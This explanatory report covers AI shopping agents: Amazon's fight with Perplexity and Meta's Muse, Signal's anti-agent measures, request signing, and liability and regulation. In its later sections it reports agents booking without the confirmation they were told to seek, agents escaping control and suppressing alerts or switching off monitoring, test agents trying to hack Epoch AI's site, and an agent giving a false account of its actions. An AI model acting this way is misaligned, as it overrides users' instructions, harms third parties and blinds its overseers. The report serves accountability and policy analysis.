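Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity continues. On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider its ruling (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

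At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended case but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). The August ruling depended on how Comet communicates with Amazon, so a court could rule differently on a version that communicates differently.

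### Amazon's block of Muse

Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. On 20 September 2026, 12 days after Muse launched, Amazon began blocking it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's Conditions of Use.

According to Constantin, Amazon's main complaints were that Meta hadn't told it Muse would use the store, that Muse didn't identify itself, that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details, and that it collected data from their accounts. An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which respect a restaurant's or airline's decision about whether to take part.

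Meta didn't respond to several news organisations' questions about the block. At launch, it had said that login details go into secure storage and that Muse can use them without seeing them. The two companies' statements are compatible, because Meta doesn't deny storing passwords, and Amazon may object to another company holding them even if the model can't read them.

Amazon's position is fairly consistent with its own conduct. Its Buy for Me feature, which shops on other brands' sites, identifies itself and lets those brands opt out, according to The Paypers. But Amazon has also tried to block agents from Google and OpenAI, so it objects to more than Muse's design. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has by contrast confirmed that Muse would be able to complete purchases through its platform. Agents may bring customers to Shopify's merchants, but Amazon already has customers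 and could lose their attention.

### Signal's restrictions

Signal has a different reason to refuse agents. One person's agent can copy other people's messages to a company's server without their consent. After Reuters found that Muse could read Signal messages through permissions on the user's device, Signal announced on 20 November 2026 that it would restrict screenshots on phones.

Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* reports that Signal added a "Block Siri AI" setting, on by default, for iPhones with iOS 27. On Android, Signal uses its existing "Screen security" option to stop AI assistants from capturing the screen. If Signal detects a screenshot on an iPhone, or an assistant reading the screen on Android, it offers to turn the protection off. The final decision is therefore the user's, a choice Amazon doesn't give its customers.

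Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, called the measures "incomplete", according to The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026). They don't stop an agent from reading notifications or searching files, and they don't protect messages on the phone of someone who has switched them off. Signal said it couldn't offer reliable screenshot protection on Macs.

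Amazon can refuse an agent's request before sending a page, but once a message is on the phone, Signal has to rely on the operating system to keep the agent out. Signal has asked Apple, Google and Microsoft for better ways to block agents.

### How an agent can identify itself

The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is with an honest user-agent string. Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. But anyone can copy that text, so a fraudster could disguise a program as Muse.

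A signed request is much harder to fake. The provider creates two matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. For each request, its software uses the private key to calculate a signature from details such as the site's address and an expiry time. The site checks the signature with the public key. In 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published a common format for such signatures.

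A toy example shows why the check works. Suppose the software has reduced a request's details to the number 4, the private key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. "Mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33.

- The provider signs: 4⁷ mod 33 = 16.
- The site checks: 16³ mod 33 = 4, which matches the request.

If someone changed the request so that its number became 5, the signature 16 would no longer match. In this example, anyone could work out the private key from the public one, but real keys are far too large for that.

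If Muse signed its requests, Amazon would know that they came from Meta's system and that nobody had altered the signed details. But Amazon would not know whether the user had approved the purchase or whether a hostile page had hijacked the agent.

Signing requests is harder for an agent that runs on the user's computer, as Comet's does. If Perplexity put the same private key in every copy of the browser, someone could extract it and impersonate any copy. To avoid this, Perplexity would have to give each copy its own key or sign the requests on its servers, and a court might treat server-side signing as evidence of greater control by Perplexity.

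### How single-use cards work

An agent can also pay without holding the user's real card number. Muse uses single-use cards from Link, a service of the payment company Stripe, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. Cards of this kind generally work as follows:

1. The user saves a real card with the payment service and approves a purchase.
2. The service creates a new card number, often with a spending limit and an expiry date.
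3. The agent types that number into the shop's ordinary payment form.
4. The service checks the charge against the limit, takes the money from the real card and closes the number.

A thief who gets the number after the payment can't use it. A spending limit can also catch some of the agent's mistakes. If the Leeds organiser approved £654 for Mill House because her agent had misread the price of lunch, a card limited to £654 would reject the true charge of £920. It would still accept £640 for the room alone, so it wouldn't catch the mistake if Mill House billed for lunch later.

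A shop can't tell from a single-use card that an agent is buying, because the card looks like any other. A single-use card also gives little protection if the customer has saved her own card in the account the agent is using, since the agent may be able to pay with that one.

### What identification would settle

If agents signed their requests, a site could treat them differently from people without guessing which was which. The City Library in Leeds could let an agent check which rooms are free but ask the organiser to confirm the booking herself. If one provider's agent kept making false bookings, the library could block only that agent and complain to its provider. Both sides would also have better records of who had sent each request.

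Identification wouldn't decide whether the site has to let the agent in, but it would strengthen the site's position, because an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. Smith noted that an honest user-agent string would have allowed Amazon to keep Comet out. Perplexity therefore had a practical reason not to send one. Providers are more likely to identify their agents if sites promise not to refuse them just for identifying themselves as agents.

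The remaining questions are commercial. A shop might want a commission on each sale, a guarantee that the agent will show the shop's recommendations, or an agreement about who pays for mistaken orders. Amazon blocked Meta's agent even though Meta has more to offer in such negotiations than a small company. Facebook and Instagram users have been able to buy Amazon products inside those apps since 2023, and Meta has agreed to spend billions of dollars on computing with Amazon's chips.

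Smaller providers will probably get worse terms, and people who run their own agents with software such as OpenClaw may get no deal at all. These people could sign their agents' requests too, but a signature proves only who holds a key, and a shop that admits only agents from companies it has a deal with would still refuse theirs.

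## Who is responsible when an agent causes harm, and who checks it?

When an agent buys something its user didn't want, the user will usually have to pay first, then try to recover the money from the provider. Courts have to settle such disputes with ordinary rules on contracts, negligence and faulty products, and providers' terms often limit what users can claim. Outsiders can check little about an agent's safety in advance. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents that researchers examined at the end of 2025 came with published safety tests of the agent itself.

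### One unwanted booking

Suppose a woman in Leeds asks her agent to find a cottage for a weekend in March and to check with her before paying. The agent finds one for £380 and books it without asking. The owner's website clearly says that bookings are non-refundable. (A Meta employee reported a similar problem with Muse and an Airbnb stay.)

The cottage's owner has the strongest position. He received a name, a card payment and an acceptance of his terms, and he had no way of knowing about her instruction. English law generally judges an agreement by how it looks to a reasonable person on the other side. Under the federal E-SIGN Act in the United States, a contract can be valid even if an "electronic agent" helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. The usual 14-day right to cancel an online purchase doesn't help her, because UK and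 EU rules exempt accommodation booked for specific dates.

She would have a better case if the website had hidden the refund terms, or if the owner had known that the booking was a mistake. But it is hard to say who knew what when software makes the deal. Tay (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Comparative Guide*, points to a Singapore Court of Appeal decision on automated contracts, Quoine v B2C2 (2020), as especially relevant to agents. A fault on a trading platform had led a customer's program to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The platform cancelled the trades, and the court ruled that it had broken its contract. To decide whether the customer had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what the program's author had known and believed. The same test may not work for agents, because that program followed fixed rules, whereas nobody at an AI company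 decides in advance how a model will respond to a particular booking page.

Her card company would normally have to refund a payment she hadn't authorised. But she had saved her card in the agent and allowed it to buy things, and the company may argue that this counts as authorisation. Under US debit card rules, if a customer gives someone her card, that person's payments generally count as authorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. The rule refers to a "person", so it is unclear whether it covers an agent. UK credit card companies also share a seller's liability for breach of contract, but the cottage's owner hasn't breached one.

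That leaves the provider, whose product ignored her instruction.

### What she would have to prove

A person harmed by an agent can't sue it, because it has no legal personality. It can't own money, make a contract for itself or appear as a defendant. Companies aren't human either, but the law lets them own assets, which a court can order them to use to pay damages. If a court held an agent liable, the agent would have nothing to pay with, and its provider might avoid paying.

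After its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, Air Canada similarly suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. The Ninth Circuit also treated Comet's agent as a tool, though in a case about hacking law.

A contract claim against the provider needs a promise, a breach and a resulting loss. The promise may be in the terms or in the product's description. Meta, for example, told customers that Muse would check with them before making a purchase. In the UK, digital content that a consumer pays for must match its description, and the seller can't use its terms to remove that right.

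For negligence, the woman would have to show that the provider owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. US courts sometimes use a formula from the judge Learned Hand to decide whether someone should have taken a precaution. It was required if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the precaution is a confirmation screen that takes 20 seconds to read. If people's time is worth £12 an hour, B is about 7p. If the agent makes one unwanted £380 booking in every 1,000, P × L is 38p, so the provider should have made sure the agent asked. At one in 10,000 it is 3.8p, and leaving out the screen would be defensible. The provider may know the real rate, but its customers usually don't.

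Even if the provider was careless, the woman may not win compensation for negligence, because she lost only money. Courts in England and many other places rarely award it for a purely financial loss unless the two sides had a special relationship.

Under product liability law, she wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but she would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. That damage normally has to be an injury or harm to property. The cottage booking is neither, so contract and consumer law give her the best chance. The EU's new product liability rules could help a customer there if an agent deleted her family photos.

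### The provider's terms and the dog's owner

Providers use their terms to pass much of this risk to users. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms made users responsible for everything Claude did on their behalf. OpenAI's 2025 terms for customers outside Europe limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. A US subscriber who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, about half the price of the cottage. Consumer law can override such limits, but most people won't go to court over a few hundred pounds.

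Singapore's government also emphasises the user's responsibility. In an advisory on personal agents published on 6 November 2026, three of its agencies told people that they remain responsible for how they use agents, including what the agents do for them. "Depending on the circumstances and applicable laws, you may also be held liable," the advisory adds, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*. The advisory is consumer advice and doesn't create any new liability.

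The advisory recommends one-time approvals instead of an "always-allow" setting. It also recommends setting limits in an app rather than typing them into a chat, because agents may not follow chat instructions consistently. By that standard, the woman in Leeds used the weaker method. CNA reports that the agencies also advise users to check their agent's activity history for unfamiliar payments or new payees, and to tell people when an agent has sent them a message.

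Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, holds the company that releases an agent responsible for the harm it causes. He compared the company to a dog owner, telling the Daily Caller News Foundation, "You can't say 'not my fault, the dog went rogue.'"

His comparison doesn't make it entirely clear whether the user or the provider is the dog's owner. The user chose the agent and gave it a payment card, but the provider trained it, can change its behaviour overnight and can switch it off for everyone. A dog breeder has less control than that after a sale. When users run the software themselves, as with OpenClaw, the user looks much more like the owner.

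Schneier and the Singapore agencies disagree less than they seem to, because both could be right about the same booking. The cottage's owner could hold the woman to the contract, since he dealt with her and relied on her payment. She could then claim the money back from the provider, which built the product that failed to prompt her. Terms that block her claim would leave her with a loss she did little to cause.

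A sensible way to divide responsibility is to ask who could most easily have prevented the mistake. In this case it was the provider. If the agent had shown the user the price, dates and refund terms, and she had approved them without reading, she could have prevented the mistake by reading them. If the confirmation had left out the refund terms, the provider would again bear much of the responsibility.

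Many agents involve more than two parties. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses set up agents that run on OpenAI's models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* points out that HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and that its customers can't inspect the model. If such an agent sent a harmful email, the recipient might not know whether to blame the model, HubSpot's software or the customer's settings.

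### European rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI that runs in the cloud. Manufacturers can be liable for defects that arise after the sale if they still control the product, for instance through updates. The directive covers injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

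The directive also helps claimants who can't examine how the technology works. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. The court can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

It still wouldn't pay for an unwanted cottage, because the loss is only financial. Dots and Muse were already on sale before 9 December, so courts may have to decide whether a later update counts as a new product. Free open-source software developed outside a business is exempt, and the UK isn't covered. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier, so national law still governs those claims.

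The EU AI Act, by contrast, regulates companies in advance but doesn't give injured customers compensation. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models also have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

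The Act has no separate category for agents, so these duties apply to them mainly through the model. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and access to tools when deciding whether the stricter duties apply. OpenAI and Anthropic supply both the model and the agent, so they have to consider how an agent might use the model's abilities. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model doesn't normally take on the model developer's duties, but it must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as recruitment and credit checks, but not holiday bookings, and most of them don't apply yet.

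### US investigations and lawsuits

US authorities have relied mostly on consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and it issued formal demands for information in mid-October. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an Axios report that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.

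According to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. That is his opinion, not a ruling. At the start of October, Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency hadn't said whether it had found any violation, and no finding has become public since.

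California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the breach of Hugging Face and other incidents during testing. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised strict control of its experiments but deliberately left out safeguards and missed signs that agents had escaped. It accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a community.

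The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were self-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), the attorney general's office says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions.

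OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be only $400,000, though a court could count violations differently. The state also wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. These demands could matter more than the penalties.

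Nine other states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT rather than its agents. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes eight suits filed on 14 October, each in the state's own court. *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) lists the states as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight states allege that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions and helped people plan violence.

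Florida had filed a similar suit in June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) explains that its claims include negligence and strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. A decision on the strict liability claim could affect agents too, if the court has to decide whether ChatGPT counts as a product.

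| Action | Main subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FTC inquiry | Consumer risks at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies | Information demands issued; no finding announced |
| California's suit | OpenAI's testing of agents and its safety promises | Filed 16 November; no ruling known |
| Suits by eight states | ChatGPT's design and marketing | Filed 14 October; no ruling known |
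| Florida's suit | ChatGPT's safety and marketing | Filed 1 June; no ruling known |

A wider group of attorneys general has written to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to keep all relevant records and to stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show the tests were safe. They also alleged that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws.

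### What agent developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, shows how little outsiders can learn about most agents. It covers 30 agents, selected from 95 candidates, that were available on 31 December 2025. Each had to pursue complex goals with limited supervision, act on its surroundings through tools and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be a general-purpose product that people could use without programming. In addition, either the product had to attract wide public interest, or its developer had to be worth at least $1 billion or belong to certain AI industry or safety initiatives.

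Seven experts recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, or 1,350 in all, and at least one other person checked every entry. The companies had four weeks to correct mistakes. Almost a quarter replied, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

The Index rates autonomy on a five-level scale based on the user's role. At level 1 the user directs the work and makes the decisions, and at level 5 the user only watches. One product can cover several levels. ChatGPT agent, for example, ranged from level 2 to level 4.

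| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy | Safety information missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | Levels 1–3 | 44% |
| Browser | 5 | Levels 4–5 | 60% |
| Business | 13 | Levels 1–2 during set-up, 3–5 once running | 66% |

Thirteen of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index reached what the researchers called frontier levels of autonomy. According to the Index's *Further Details*, developers disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of these: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Testing the underlying model isn't enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, its memory and how much it may do alone. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and 23 had no public information on outside testing.

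The researchers used only public information and what companies told them, and they didn't test the agents. If they found no evaluation of an agent, that doesn't show that the company did none or that the agent is dangerous, and a published evaluation may still be weak. The list predates Muse, Dots and Claude Duet, and it includes the discontinued ChatGPT Atlas. It is still good evidence of how much customers and regulators could find out about these products when they were spreading.

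### Incident reports, audits and logs

Incident reports would show outsiders how often agents go wrong and help other companies avoid the same faults. California's complaint made public OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy nonprofit Encode told the Daily Caller News Foundation that, for each incident companies disclose, many more probably never become public.

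The burden depends largely on what companies must report. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by harms such as death, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure, so an unwanted booking wouldn't count. A rule that covered every bad purchase would overwhelm regulators with minor complaints. One solution is to require prompt reports of serious cases and regular totals for the rest, such as the number of disputed purchases per million. Companies that report honestly could still seem worse than those that don't check for problems, and attackers could learn of a weakness from a detailed report before the company has fixed it.

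An independent audit could test a provider's claim that its agent asks before it pays. The Business Times' *How human should an AI agent seem?* reports that a Singapore government agency announced three initiatives for testing agents in October. But auditors need access to confidential systems, and their results may go out of date when the provider changes the model. An auditor who depends on the provider for fees or access may also hesitate to criticise it.

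Audits can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. In October 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs gave an impossible task to agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The agents tried to hack the live website of Epoch AI, an AI research nonprofit, to find answers that didn't exist. Google's safeguards were on, but the testers had often told the agents never to give up, and some runs had internet access. Both organisations say the agents reached no private data. Epoch AI, which hadn't known about the first experiment in advance, now wants testers to obtain written consent, monitor their agents and report problems.

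An action log records what the agent read, what it did, which approvals it requested and how the user answered. In the cottage case, the log could show whether the agent asked before paying and whether the confirmation mentioned the refund terms, which would probably settle most of the dispute between the woman and the provider. In the Index, ten of the 30 agents showed detailed records of their actions, and another six gave only a summary of their reasoning.

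The record has to come from software the agent can't change, because an agent's own account can be false, as Grok Bot's was. California's complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

A complete log of an agent's actions costs money to store, but the bigger problem is privacy. The log could contain copies of emails, bank pages and messages from people who never agreed to use the agent, and a thief could steal them all at once. Providers could reduce this risk by encrypting the log, deleting it after a fixed period, and recording which messages the agent opened but not their text. But if they delete the log too soon, a user who discovers in March that the agent made an unwanted booking in January may have no record of what it did.
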